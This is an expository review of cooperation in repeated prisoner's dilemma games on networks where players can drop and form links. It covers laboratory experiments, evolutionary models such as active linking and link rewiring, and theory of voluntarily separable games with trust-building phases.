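# Cooperation in repeated prisoner's dilemma networks when players can drop and form links

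## The game, the network and the freedom to change partners

The prisoner's dilemma is a game for two players who each choose to cooperate or to defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both would do better if both cooperated. Economists, sociologists and biologists use it as a model of trade, teamwork and other dealings in which one side can take the benefit and leave the other with the cost. On a network, each member of a group plays the game with several others at once, round after round. Cooperation in such groups usually declines on a fixed network, where the experimenter decides once and for all who plays with whom. Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011), in *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, found that it stayed high when players could frequently drop partners and take on new ones. Researchers since then have tried to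 establish why a changeable network has this effect, how often partners must be able to change, and how much players need to know about one another's past. (Most of the literature calls the two kinds of network static and dynamic.)

### Payoffs

Four payoffs define the game. A player who defects on a cooperator earns T, two cooperators earn R each, two defectors earn P each, and a player who cooperates with a defector earns S. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. A player then earns more by defecting, whether the other player cooperates or defects, but both earn less from mutual defection than from mutual cooperation. *Individual and collective gains from cooperation and reciprocity* (Abián, Bernad and colleagues, 2026) notes that many authors also require 2R > T + S, which means that a pair cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating. "Cooperator"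 and "defector" refer to what a player did in a given round, so the same person can be one now and the other later.

A common version derives all four payoffs from a cost and a larger benefit. A cooperator pays the cost for each partner, and the partner receives the benefit. A defector pays nothing and gives nothing. This version is usually called the *donation game*, and *Targeted Cooperative Actions Shape Social Networks* treats it as a particular case of the prisoner's dilemma. Rand and colleagues set the cost at 50 points and the benefit at 100, so T = 100, R = 50, P = 0 and S = −50. A defector therefore saves 50 points per partner, whether or not the partner cooperates.

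Players who have no link earn nothing from each other. On a fixed network, nobody can choose this zero, so only the differences between the four payoffs matter. When players can drop links, they compare each link with having none. Two defectors in the 50-and-100 game earn zero from each other, the same as if they had no link. In the main game of *Cooperation and assortativity with dynamic partner updating* (Wang, Suri and Watts, 2012), T, R, P and S were 7, 4, 1 and −1, so two defectors earned a point each and had a reason to stay linked.

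### Repetition

If the players know which round is the last, standard theory predicts defection throughout. Both defect in the last round because there are no later rounds for their choices to affect. Since they will defect then whatever happens earlier, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. When the end is uncertain, there is no known last round from which to start this argument. Theorists usually model this uncertainty with a continuation probability, the chance after each round that another follows.

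Suppose two players each cooperate until the other defects, then defect for good, and let δ be the continuation probability. With the payoffs 100, 50, 0 and −50, steady cooperation earns each player 50 per round, or an expected total of 50/(1 − δ), while defecting earns 100 once and nothing afterwards. Cooperating therefore earns at least as much when δ ≥ 1/2. For other payoffs the threshold is (T − R)/(T − P). Rand and colleagues used δ = 0.8, at which steady cooperation is worth 250 points and defecting at once is worth 100. Always defecting is also stable, because neither player gains by changing strategy alone.

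Experiments end the game in different ways. Gallo, Riyanto and colleagues (2022), in *Cooperation and Punishment Mechanisms in Uncertain and Dynamic Social Networks*, ran at least 25 rounds, with a 50% chance of stopping after that. Wang and colleagues' participants knew that the game would last 12 rounds. Antonioni, Sánchez and Tomassini (2016), in *Cooperation Survives and Cheating Pays in a Dynamic Network Structure*, connect this knowledge with the drop in cooperation in that study's final rounds. They told their own participants only that the game would last between 20 and 50 rounds.

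### One action for all neighbours

A player's neighbours are the people they are linked to, and therefore play with, in that round. Most experiments on changeable networks impose a single-action rule, under which a player makes one choice per round that applies to every neighbour. Someone with six neighbours either spends 300 points to give each of them 100, or spends nothing and gives nothing. Cooperating under this rule resembles contributing to a common fund that benefits all of a player's neighbours.

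Antonioni and colleagues justify the rule by arguing that if players could choose separately for each neighbour, "the network disappears", leaving only a collection of independent two-person games. Gallo and colleagues defend the rule on the same ground. But the rule makes the game less realistic, since people outside the laboratory can help one acquaintance and snub another. For that reason, Melamed, Simpson and Harrell (2017) let players choose separately for each neighbour in *Prosocial Orientation Alters Network Dynamics and Fosters Cooperation*.

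In a two-person game, a player who answers defection with defection hurts only the defector. Under the single-action rule, a player with several neighbours who does this also withdraws the benefit from those who cooperated. Gallo and colleagues call this response action punishment and contrast it with network punishment, in which a player cuts the link to a defector or refuses to form one. *Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks* similarly distinguishes changing one's own behaviour, which shifts the level of cooperation in the whole group, from "tie reciprocity". Action punishment can also spread defection, because a neighbour who has done nothing wrong may respond to it by defecting too. This may happen when the neighbour is a conditional cooperator, someone who cooperates when enough others do. Wang and colleagues cite estimates that up to half of people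 are conditional cooperators.

### A player with three neighbours

If a player in the 50-and-100 game has two neighbours who cooperate and one who defects, and all three will act the same way next round, the player's earnings depend on whether the player first cuts the link to the defector.

| The player's action | With all three links | After cutting the defector |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 50 + 50 − 50 = 50 | 50 + 50 = 100 |
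| Defect | 100 + 100 + 0 = 200 | 100 + 100 = 200 |

After the cut, a cooperating player no longer loses 50 points to the defector, while a defecting player's score is unchanged. Defecting still earns 100 points more than cooperating, down from 150, because the gap is always 50 points per neighbour. As long as a player has any neighbours, changing links cannot close that gap within a single round. A self-interested player's reason to cooperate therefore has to come from later rounds, through the partners they keep, lose or attract.

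If the player keeps all three links and retaliates by defecting, the defecting neighbour's income from the player falls from 100 to 0, and each cooperating neighbour's falls from 50 to −50. If the player instead cuts the link to the defector and goes on cooperating, the defector loses the same 100 and the other two lose nothing. But retaliating earns the player 200 points in that round, while cutting the link and cooperating earns only 100. This makes defections in the data hard to interpret, since one that looks like punishment may be self-interest.

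How much a defector loses when a partner drops their link depends on what the defector can do next. A defector who finds another cooperator in the following round loses very little.

### Incentives and assortment

Wang and colleagues name two ways in which the freedom to change partners could raise cooperation, one of which is through incentives. Cooperators refuse to partner with defectors, so players who might have defected cooperate to keep their partners. In *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* (2013), Jordan, Rand and colleagues add that a player may also cooperate to attract new partners. Someone surrounded by defectors has little reason to cooperate on a fixed network, but may have reason to on a changeable one if cooperators elsewhere in the group are choosing whom to link to.

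The other route is assortment, the degree to which cooperators are linked to each other more often than chance would produce. It can help even if the threat of losing partners deters nobody. Cooperators who leave defectors and find each other earn R from most of their links and seldom get S, while defectors have fewer people to exploit. Conditional cooperators in such a cluster also keep cooperating because most of their partners do.

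Wang and colleagues measured assortment as the share of links that joined two cooperators minus the share expected if the players were shuffled at random over the same network. If half of a large group cooperates, about a quarter of links should join two cooperators by chance, so if 40% of links actually do, assortment is about 15 percentage points. The measure falls to zero when everyone cooperates, because there are no defectors to avoid. Low assortment in a highly cooperative group may therefore mean that the incentive has worked so well that few defectors remain, and is not evidence that partner choice has failed.

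The two routes are hard to separate in practice because a cooperator who drops a defector both punishes the defector and leaves the remaining network more sorted. Rand and colleagues report both an incentive to cooperate and a large change in the structure of the network.

### Rules for changing links

Studies that let players change partners differ in how much freedom they give. In some, chance decides which pair of players may reconsider their link. In others, the players make all or part of that choice themselves. Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues (2014), in *Know Thy Neighbor*, let each player either drop a neighbour or ask for a randomly drawn new one in each round, but not both.

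| Experiment | Who picks the pair | Who decides on a new link | Who can cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rand and colleagues (2011) | Chance: 10% or 30% of all pairs each round | One member of the pair, drawn at random | The same member |
| Wang and colleagues (2012) | The players | Both | Either |
| Antonioni and colleagues (2014) | A player chooses to drop a cooperator or a defector; chance picks new partners | Both | Either |
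| Melamed and colleagues (2017) | A player chooses whom to drop; chance picks the replacement | Neither | Either |
| Gallo and colleagues (2022) | Chance: 6 or 33 of the 66 pairs each round | Both | Either |

Consent matters because players can punish defectors by refusing links as well as by cutting them. Under the rules of Rand and colleagues, which Jordan and colleagues describe in detail, a randomly selected defector can link to a cooperator without the cooperator's consent. The cooperator can break the link only when the same pair is randomly drawn again and the cooperator is given the decision. The probability of this in any round is 0.15 at the higher update rate and 0.05 at the lower one, so the average wait is nearly seven rounds or twenty rounds, in a game with an expected length of five. Wang and colleagues object to such designs, which they call "active linking", because people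 outside the laboratory can choose among many potential partners and new relationships normally need both sides' agreement. In their own experiment, a rejected proposal used up one of the player's permitted changes, so players had a reason to approach people who were likely to accept.

In almost all studies, a player can drop a link without the other player's consent. Gallo and colleagues call this a natural assumption for relationships that are not legally binding. Requiring both players to agree would make dropping links ineffective as a punishment, since a defector who profits from a cooperator would be unlikely to agree to let them go.

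The rules also differ on what happens after a player cuts a link. Melamed and colleagues gave the player who cut the link a random new partner they had not met, but gave the dropped player no replacement, so being dropped left a player with one fewer partner even when many strangers were willing to link. In the experiment reported in *Reputations for treatment of outgroup members*, participants could cut one link every four rounds, and only those who did could ask for a new one. The players of Wang and colleagues could add links without cutting any, until nearly everyone was linked to everyone else.

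### What players can see

Players need some record of past behaviour to decide whom to drop or accept. With perfect observation, they have accurate and free information about the past actions of every current and possible partner. A record can fall short of this demanding standard by being inaccurate, leaving out some current or possible partners, covering only some past rounds, or not being free.

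Records can be wrong by accident or deliberately falsified. In half of their treatments, Gallo and colleagues reversed each player's intended action with 15% probability, and neighbours saw only the resulting action, so an apparent defector might have meant to cooperate. In the 2016 experiment by Antonioni and colleagues, some groups could pay to improve their displayed score, at 4 points per unit for a single round. Outside the laboratory, much of the record travels as gossip, and Takács, Gross and colleagues (2021) observe in *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation* that gossip can contain honest mistakes and strategic lies.

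Coverage is the most disputed of the four. A global record shows the past actions of everyone in the group, and a local record shows only those of a player's current neighbours. Wang and colleagues provided a global record. The simulated players of Abián and colleagues know less than a local record would show, because each remembers only how a given partner treated it. A player may also know exactly what their partners have just done but nothing about a stranger who proposes a link. In *Reputation is required for cooperation to emerge in dynamic networks*, Cuesta, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2018) argue that knowing what partners have just done already counts as reputation, since players can use it to decide which links to cut.

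Rand and colleagues showed a player what the other person had done in the previous round, while Wang and colleagues showed up to five rounds. A longer record can still leave out the order of moves. In 2016, Antonioni and colleagues showed only how many times a player had cooperated in the last five rounds, so someone whose only defection was in the latest round looked the same as someone who had defected in the first of the five and cooperated ever since.

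Most experimenters let players see a potential partner's past behavior for free. In two of the three conditions of the 2014 experiment by Antonioni and colleagues, players had to pay to see what a potential partner had just done. The price was about half of what a player would earn from one round of mutual cooperation in one condition, and nearly all of it in the other.

Few experiments provide all four. Wang and colleagues come closest, since they gave players a free, accurate record of everyone in the group, though it covered only the previous five rounds of a twelve-round game. For the incentive route, whom the record covers probably matters more than how far back it goes. A player can drop a neighbour who has defected using only a local record, but needs a record that includes strangers to turn away one who defected on somebody else.

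## Models in which links respond to behaviour

Several years before Rand and colleagues tested the idea on people, theorists predicted that partner choice would raise cooperation. Their models come from evolutionary game theory, the study of how strategies spread through a population when more successful ones gain followers. The players do not plan ahead. In the simplest models, each player either cooperates with everyone or defects on everyone, round after round, and occasionally switches to the strategy of someone who is doing better.

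Both links and strategies change in these models, and much depends on which change faster. If strategies change faster, the network is effectively fixed, and defection can spread before cooperators drop their links to defectors. If links change faster, cooperators have time to link to one another before defection spreads.

### Learning whom to visit

In *A Dynamic Model of Social Network Formation*, Skyrms and Pemantle (2000) described the joint evolution of strategies and networks as almost completely unexplored. In their model, each player visits one other player per round. Each player starts with a weight of 1 on every other player, and the chance of visiting someone is proportional to the weight on them. After a visit, each of the two players adds their own payoff to their weight on the other.

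The main game they studied is the Stag Hunt, which is a coordination game rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Two stag hunters earn 1 each, a rabbit hunter earns 0.75 whatever the other player does, and a stag hunter who meets a rabbit hunter earns nothing. Each player does best by matching the other, so a population can settle on all stag or all rabbit. If players meet at random, hunting stag earns more on average only when more than 75% of them do it.

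Changing partners removes that obstacle. A stag hunter gains nothing from visiting a rabbit hunter, so the weight on that visit stays at 1 while the weights among stag hunters keep growing. Skyrms and Pemantle proved that if nobody changes strategy, forgets or makes random visits, stag hunters eventually visit only each other. They then earn 1, while rabbit hunters earn 0.75, however few stag hunters there are.

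Skyrms and Pemantle next let players switch, with a fixed probability, to whichever type had done best in the previous round. After 1,000 rounds, everyone hunted stag in 22% of simulations when this probability was 0.1 and in 71% when it was 0.01. In the rest, everyone hunted rabbit. When the starting weights were 1,000, so a single payoff hardly changed anyone's habits, fewer than 1% of simulations at either probability ended with everyone hunting stag.

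Sorting players by type is enough to secure a good outcome in the Stag Hunt, because a stag hunter among stag hunters has no reason to switch. In the prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator is still tempted to defect even when surrounded by cooperators, because T is greater than R.

### Moving links away from defectors

Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006), in *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties*, simulated the harder game with 1,000 players. Half the players were cooperators, and all players started with the same number of links. In the most demanding case, T, R, P and S were 2, 1, 0 and −1, which are the payoffs of the 50-and-100 game divided by 50.

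At each step the computer revises either a strategy or a link. To revise a strategy, it picks a player A and one of A's neighbours, B. A then copies B with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(B's total payoff − A's total payoff))).

The number β sets how strongly earnings affect whether A copies B. At β = 0, A copies B half the time regardless of what either earns, and at very high β, A copies B only if B earns more. Santos and colleagues mostly used β = 0.005, which gives A about a 57% chance of copying B if B earned 60 more.

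Every player wants to keep links to cooperators and move links away from defectors. When a cooperator is linked to a defector, a formula of the same kind, applied to their earnings, determines whether the cooperator can move the link. If so, the cooperator moves it to one of the defector's other neighbours, chosen at random. Defectors also look for cooperators, so this neighbour may well be a cooperator. When two defectors are linked, the formula determines which of them keeps the link and moves its other end. The total number of links never changes, and new partners cannot refuse a link.

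Santos and colleagues varied W, the number of link revisions per strategy revision. With an average of 30 links per player and a benefit of cooperation twice its cost, cooperators died out at low values of W and took over the whole population when W was above about 4. They quote a rule for fixed networks, applicable when earnings have little influence, under which cooperators would need a benefit more than 30 times the cost to have a chance.

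At a value of 4, players make only about 4,000 link revisions among the population's 15,000 links in the time that each player reconsiders their strategy once on average. The critical value rises with the number of links per player, because players have more bad links to repair, and falls when earnings have less influence on whom players copy.

### Active linking

In *Co-evolution of strategy and structure in complex networks with dynamical linking*, Pacheco, Traulsen and Nowak (2006) used a short calculation to explain why changing links can remove the dilemma. They called the process active linking, a term Wang and colleagues use differently.

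Cooperators and defectors may differ in how eagerly they seek links. An unlinked pair forms a link at a rate *a*, the product of the two players' eagerness. An existing link breaks at a rate *g*, which depends on whether it joins two cooperators, two defectors or one of each. Suppose a population could have N links of one type and currently has X. The number then changes at the rate

dX/dt = a(N − X) − gX.

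The first term counts new links and the second counts broken ones. They balance when X/N = a/(a + g). This fraction, written φ, is the share of possible links that exist and the share of time any one pair spends linked.

Suppose that the forming and breaking of links reach a balance before anyone changes strategy. Two players who are linked for a share φ of the time earn, on average, φ times the payoff in the original game. The network can then be left out of the calculation, because average payoffs are the same as if everyone played everyone else all the time for φ_CC·R, φ_CD·T, φ_CD·S and φ_DD·P, where the subscripts give the two players' strategies.

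In one illustrative case, the payoffs T, R, P and S are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and an unlinked pair waits ten rounds on average for a link. Links between two cooperators last 90 rounds, links between two defectors last 10, and mixed links last a little over 4.

| Player and partner | Original payoff | Share of time linked | New payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator with cooperator | R = 3 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
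| Defector with cooperator | T = 5 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Cooperator with defector | S = 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Defector with defector | P = 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The new payoffs turn the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game like the Stag Hunt. Cooperating earns more than defecting when the partner cooperates (2.7 versus 1.5), and defecting still earns more when the partner defects (0.5 versus 0).

Cooperation spreads if more than about 29% of players already cooperate, and dies out if fewer do. In a large population where a share x cooperates, a cooperator earns an average of 2.7x from each other player, and a defector earns 1.5x + 0.5(1 − x), or x + 0.5. The two are equal when 1.7x = 0.5, which gives x ≈ 0.29.

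Defecting on a linked partner still earns more in each round. Cooperators earn more overall only because they spend three times as long linked to other cooperators as defectors do. This ratio must exceed T/R, which is 5/3 in this example. If links between cooperators and defectors existed more than 54% of the time, defecting would earn more from both kinds of partner and the game would remain a prisoner's dilemma.

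For a game with cost c and benefit b, Pacheco and colleagues write the condition as r > c/b, where r = (φ_CC − φ_CD)/φ_CC measures how much rarer mixed links are than links between cooperators. The condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule, under which helping relatives can evolve if they are closely enough related. The share of cooperators needed at the start is about (1 − r)c / (r(b − c)). With the link shares in the table, r is 2/3, which meets the condition in the 50-and-100 game. But half of the players must cooperate at the start, because a cooperator in that game loses points to every defector.

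Multiplying all the rates by ten would leave every φ unchanged. Faster rates help links reach their balance before strategies change, but they do not make that balance more favourable to cooperators. The balance depends on how selectively links break and how easily players replace them. Suppose cooperators and defectors are equally eager to form links, and a link between cooperators lasts four times as long as a mixed one. If the link between cooperators lasts as long as the average wait for a new link, r is 0.6 and the benefit must exceed 1.7 times the cost. If it lasts ten times as long as that wait, r falls to 0.21 and the benefit must exceed 4.7 times the cost, because dropped defectors find new partners quickly.

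Payoffs add up over links in this model, so cooperators gain from having more partners as well as better ones. Yoshino and Masuda (2010), in *Evolution of cooperation is a robust outcome in the prisoner's dilemma*, found that active linking also raised cooperation when they normalised payoffs instead of using the totals.

### A minimum update rate

Experimenters later took two predictions from these models, the first being that cooperation requires links to update at some minimum rate. Santos and colleagues predict a sharp threshold, with cooperators dying out below it and taking over above it. Pacheco and colleagues describe a gradual transition. Pacheco's group simulated 100 players in a game where cooperators needed a little over a third of the population, starting with half cooperating and everyone linked. Defectors won when linking was slow, and cooperators almost always won when it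 was fast. The outcome switched within a tenfold range of the relative speed of link and strategy changes, although the paper's text and figure caption are inconsistent about which was slower in that range.

Pacheco and colleagues plotted the share of 100 simulations that ended with everyone cooperating. A value of 40% means that everyone ended up cooperating in 40 simulations, not that 40% of players cooperated. The curve can therefore rise gradually even when individual simulations have all-or-nothing outcomes. Its steepness depends on β. Santos and colleagues likewise found smoother transitions when earnings had less influence on copying, though they varied the payoffs and kept the update rate constant.

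Bara, Turrini and Andrighetto (2022), in *Enabling Imitation-Based Cooperation in Dynamic Social Networks*, argue that models disagree about the threshold because their assumptions differ. Their simulations had 20 players, 15 of whom cooperated at the start, and ran long enough for each pair's link to be revised about five times. At each step, one player from a random pair formed a link with the other if the other cooperated, and cut any existing link if the other defected. The outcome depended on how players changed strategy and on the network they started with.

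When players copied any neighbour who earned more, most starting networks led to general defection unless links changed at least ten times as fast as strategies. When cooperators started to defect only after most of their neighbours had, cooperation survived at every linking speed. Cooperation was lowest at middle speeds when players copied higher earners but the cooperators began fully linked to one another and the defectors began isolated. With slow linking, the cooperators converted defectors faster than new ones linked to them. At middle speeds, enough defectors linked to the cooperators to spread defection. With very fast linking, strategies changed too slowly for defection to spread before the simulation ended.

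Bara and colleagues conclude that the threshold is largely a by-product of stopping after a limited number of rounds and would disappear given unlimited time. This fits their first case, where only about half of the possible strategy changes had taken place at the apparent threshold. It does not explain the result of Santos and colleagues, who ran each simulation until one type had taken over or 100 million generations had passed. The distinction matters less for a short experiment, because a group moving slowly towards defection can still look cooperative when play stops. Experimental results are also divided. Bara and colleagues count Rand and colleagues and Jordan and colleagues as evidence for a threshold, and Wang and colleagues as finding none.

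### Unequal numbers of links

The other prediction is that players will differ more in how many links they have when the network can change. Under active linking, this happens because cooperators have more links than defectors. In an illustrative group of 100 with 50 cooperators and the link shares from the table, a cooperator has about 59 links on average and a defector about 40. If everyone cooperates, each player has about 89 on average, and the number varies between players only by chance.

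Santos and colleagues found the same rise and fall, with the best-connected player having the most links when W was close to its critical value. At low W, cooperators disappeared before they could gather links. Near the critical value, a few cooperators survived, and players who dropped defectors linked to them instead. At higher W, there were many cooperators to choose from, so the links spread out again. An experiment with a very high update rate might therefore produce more cooperation than one with a moderate rate, but less variation in how many links players have.

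This variation also helps cooperators survive, since a cooperator with many cooperative neighbours earns a high total payoff and others tend to copy its strategy. In a follow-up model, *The evolution of prompt reaction to adverse ties* (2008), players' readiness to change links evolved along with their strategies. Defectors became quicker to move than cooperators, because no link to a defector satisfies both players. Their frequent moves made the network more uneven, which helped cooperators, but also kept cooperators from eliminating them. The review *Coevolutionary games* (2009) describes a similar pattern, in which cooperation was highest when defectors changed partners often and cooperators rarely did.

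### A proof for very large populations

Most of this work relies on simulations when links and strategies change together. Russell, Nugent and Bara (2026), in *Mean-field imitation dynamics on fast assortative networks*, proved their results by making two simplifications. They let the population become infinitely large, so that they could follow the distribution of strategies instead of individual players. They also assumed that links adjust instantly, so their results cannot show how fast links must adjust for the conclusions to hold.

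Each player has a level of cooperation from 0 to 1, and the strength of a link is the average of the two players' levels. Two full cooperators have a link of strength 1, a full cooperator and a full defector have a link of strength 1/2, and two full defectors have no link. Players gradually adjust their levels towards those of others, and do so faster towards players who earn more or with whom they have stronger links.

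Russell and colleagues proved that everyone ends up at the same level of cooperation if strategies change only by such copying. That also happens when all links have equal strength, so what matters is how high the level is. For a population that starts with only full cooperators and full defectors, they proved that average cooperation never falls if the benefit b is at least three times the cost c and the initial share of cooperators is between c/(b − c) and 1 − c/(b − c). With a benefit of 5 and a cost of 1, this range is 25% to 75%. Strictly inside the range, the final level approaches full cooperation as players become more sensitive to earnings. Cooperation can also rise when these conditions are not met.

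The lower limit on the initial share is the same as under active linking. Link strengths of 1 and 1/2 make r equal to 1/2, which reduces the formula of Pacheco and colleagues to c/(b − c). Active linking on its own would require only b > 2c. The stricter requirement arises because levels change gradually. Suppose one player has level y and everyone else has level x. That player earns (x + y)/2 × (bx − cy) from each link. Raising y slightly above x strengthens the player's links but adds to the cost, so it increases the player's earnings only if b > 3c. The 50-and-100 game does not meet this condition.

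Russell and colleagues also studied players whose cooperation levels change through random drift as well as copying. In their computer calculations, drift let a population move beyond the levels it started with and settle at high cooperation, centred near 0.8 when the benefit was three times the cost. Their proof that a stable distribution exists requires the drift to have a variance above 4 per unit of time, but the calculations used 0.01, so the proof does not cover this cooperative outcome.

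### What players must know, and whom they copy

*Strong links promote the emergence of cooperative elites* (2019) summarises earlier theory as showing that reputation information and rapid link changes are both important for cooperation. The models differ in how much information they need.

| Model | What link changes depend on | Whom players copy |
|---|---|---|
| Skyrms and Pemantle | A player's own past payoffs with each other player | The type that did best last round |
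| Santos and colleagues | A current neighbour's type and both players' earnings | A neighbour, more often one who earns more |
| Pacheco and colleagues | Both players' types, when a link breaks | A random player, more often one who earns more |
| Russell and colleagues | The exact level of cooperation of every possible partner | Everyone they have links to, especially higher earners |

In the two 2006 prisoner's dilemma models, players learn how new partners behave only after linking to them, and they leave defectors sooner than cooperators. Cooperation can therefore take over with only a local record of behaviour, which suggests that partner choice can work without everyone seeing everyone's past. In the 2026 model and the simulations of Bara and colleagues, by contrast, link changes depend on the behaviour of players who are not yet linked.

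Even the models with local information assume that the information is perfect. Links break at rates that depend on the partner's true type, so players can tell cooperators from defectors without error and without giving up any payoff to do so. Types also persist, so a partner's latest action shows what they will keep doing, and a defector cannot cooperate for a few rounds to keep a partner and then exploit them. *Repeated games and direct reciprocity under active linking* (Pacheco, Traulsen and colleagues, 2008) extended the approach to repeated games, in which players can respond to a partner's earlier actions.

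Players in the basic models do not look ahead, so none of them cooperates in order to keep a partner. The models therefore contain only one of the two routes that Wang and colleagues describe, assortment, which raises cooperators' earnings and so leads others to copy them. People might respond to the threat of losing partners before cooperators earn more, so an experiment could find high cooperation at an update rate too low to sustain it in these models.

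People may also not copy high earners at all. Bara and colleagues cite a comparison of prisoner's dilemma experiments by Grujić and colleagues, who found conditional cooperation and "payoff irrelevance", meaning that participants responded to what their neighbours did and not to what they earned. Most of the models rely on copying high earners to spread cooperation, so this finding weakens them, though cooperation may still spread without it. Russell and colleagues modelled players who ignore earnings and shift their behaviour towards that of the people they have links to. If half the population starts as full cooperators and half as full defectors, average cooperation still rises to about 61%, because cooperators have stronger links and so more influence on everyone else. With equal links it would stay at 50%.

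## Why leaving a partner deters little when past behaviour is hidden

Players in most of these models don't plan ahead. A player who does must consider how much they would lose if a partner left, which depends on what the next partner can find out about their past behaviour.

### Exclusion and escape

Suppose a game has T = 10, R = 7 and P = S = 0. This is a borderline prisoner's dilemma, because defecting on a defector earns no more than cooperating with one. Each player has one partner at a time, everyone else cooperates, and a global record shows every past defection. If nobody will link to a player who has ever defected, a defector earns 10 once and nothing afterwards. A steady cooperator expects 7/(1 − δ), so cooperating earns at least as much as defecting if δ ≥ 0.3. The threshold is the same with a fixed partner who responds to one defection by defecting forever. Cooperation can therefore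 be sustained even in a game that lasts about one and a half rounds on average.

Suppose that the record is hidden and a defector can find a new partner at once. The old partner leaves, but the new one doesn't know about the defection and cooperates, so the defector earns 10 again. Defecting in every round is worth 10/(1 − δ), which is more than the 7/(1 − δ) from cooperating at any continuation probability, and the gap grows as the expected length of the game increases. Leaving limits the partner's own losses but does not punish the defector, who would have moved on anyway.

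*Voluntarily Separable Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara, 2009) proves a general version of this result. In its model, players in a very large population meet at random and stay together until one of them leaves or dies. Nobody knows what a new partner did before. There is no equilibrium in which everyone cooperates from the first round of every partnership, because a "hit-and-run" player, who defects and leaves each time, would earn T in every round. *Computing Optimal Equilibria in Repeated Games with Restarts* (Berker and Conitzer, 2024) calls such players "serial defectors".

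Even a global record fails if players can change identities. Immorlica, Lucier and Rogers (2010), in *Emergence of Cooperation in Anonymous Social Networks Through Social Capital*, point out that someone who defects in an online community can escape their history by returning as a new user. Letting players decide what to reveal may not help either. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (2024) finds that when players meet at random and choose whether to disclose signals of their past actions, sufficiently long-lived players almost always defect in the prisoner's dilemma.

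The argument is weaker in small groups. The same paper cites proofs by Kandori, Ellison and others that relatively small communities can sustain cooperation without any information about histories, but that large ones need some. In a small group, players who meet a defector can respond by defecting on everyone, and defection then spreads until it reaches the player who began it. Most laboratory groups are small enough for this threat to matter in principle, but carrying it out would destroy cooperation for the whole group.

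### Making new partnerships costly

Players who cannot recognise a past defector can still deter defection by making every new partnership less rewarding at first. In the theory of voluntarily separable games, new partners begin with a trust-building phase, in which both defect for a fixed number of rounds before they start to cooperate. Either player leaves if the other departs from this plan. Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2025) explain in *Repeated games with partner choice* that the partners build trust during this phase by staying together, even though they both defect.

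Suppose the phase lasts one round, in which both players earn 0. A player who defects on an established partner earns 10, then 0 with a new partner, then 7 per round. A player who stays loyal earns 7 every round. The payoffs differ only in the first two rounds, so loyalty is at least as profitable as defection if 7 + 7δ ≥ 10, or δ ≥ 3/7. This condition also deters players from defecting on one partner after another, since Berker and Conitzer show that repeated defection is profitable only if a single defection is.

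With n rounds of trust-building, the condition becomes

δ + δ² + … + δⁿ ≥ (T − R)/(R − P).

The left side is what a defector loses by going through the phase again, and the right side is the temptation to defect. The table gives the lowest continuation probability that satisfies the condition for the payoffs above and for the 50-and-100 game.

| Rounds of trust-building | T = 10, R = 7, P = 0 | T = 100, R = 50, P = 0 |
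|---|---|---|
| None | Impossible | Impossible |
| 1 | 0.43 | Impossible |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| Limit as the phase gets longer | 0.30 | 0.50 |

As the phase gets longer, the threshold approaches the one for permanent exclusion. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara derive the same thresholds, but theirs apply to the probability that both partners survive a round, because a death also ends a partnership in their model.

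Trust-building uses up much of what the players could have gained. In the 50-and-100 game with δ = 0.8, two rounds of mutual defection, the shortest phase that works, reduce the value of a partnership from 250 points per player to 160. Populations may not settle on the shortest phase. *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) modelled a large population in which more successful plans become more common. Plans with more opening defections than necessary attracted the population from a wider range of starting points than the most efficient plan did.

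Any two new partners would gain by skipping the trust-building phase if they could trust each other to cooperate afterwards. But if everyone skipped it, players could again defect and leave without being punished. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara argue that if players could exchange messages when they met, they would shorten the phase only to the point where it still deterred defection.

Players cannot replace trust-building with harsher retaliation inside the partnership because, as Berker and Conitzer note, a partner who faced anything worse than starting again would leave. Kangas (2026) finds a related limit in *Strategic Exit and Unilateral Control*. A player who tries to force a fixed relation between the two players' payoffs cannot count on later rounds to correct earlier ones once the opponent can leave.

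Some information about the past can replace part of the trust-building phase. In *Voluntarily Separable Prisoner's Dilemma with Reference Letters*, players who have reached the cooperative stage can give their partner a letter to show to their next partner. Nobody can verify the letter's contents, but its existence shortens trust-building.

### Cooperators and defectors side by side

A new partnership is also risky if some of the players looking for partners are likely to defect. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara show that this risk can sustain a mixed population. In one of their examples, T, R, P and S are 60, 55, 0 and −1, and each player survives a round with probability 0.95. Nearly 90% of players looking for a partner cooperate at once, and the rest defect in the first round of a partnership and cooperate from the second. When one player of each type meets, the cooperator loses 1 point,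 the defector gains 60, and they part. Two players of the same type stay together.

Established partners in this mixed population have a reason not to defect, since their next partner might exploit them. Players earn about 54 points per round on average, even though some partnerships fail immediately. They would earn just under 50 if everyone began with a trust-building round of defection. However, the temptation in this example is small, because defecting on a cooperator earns only 5 points more than mutual cooperation. Fujiwara-Greve, Okuno-Fujiwara and Suzuki (2010), in *Voluntarily Separable Repeated Games with Social Norms*, let players choose among many degrees of cooperation and again found a stable mixture, this time of cooperators and short-sighted defectors.

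Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Opting out against defection leads to stable coexistence with cooperation*, obtained coexistence from a simpler rule, often called out-for-tat. Every player, cooperator or defector, leaves a partner who defects and stays with one who cooperates. Pairs of cooperators also break up by chance with probability ρ per round. For a benefit b and a cost c, a stable mixture exists if

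ρ < ((b − c)/(b + c))².

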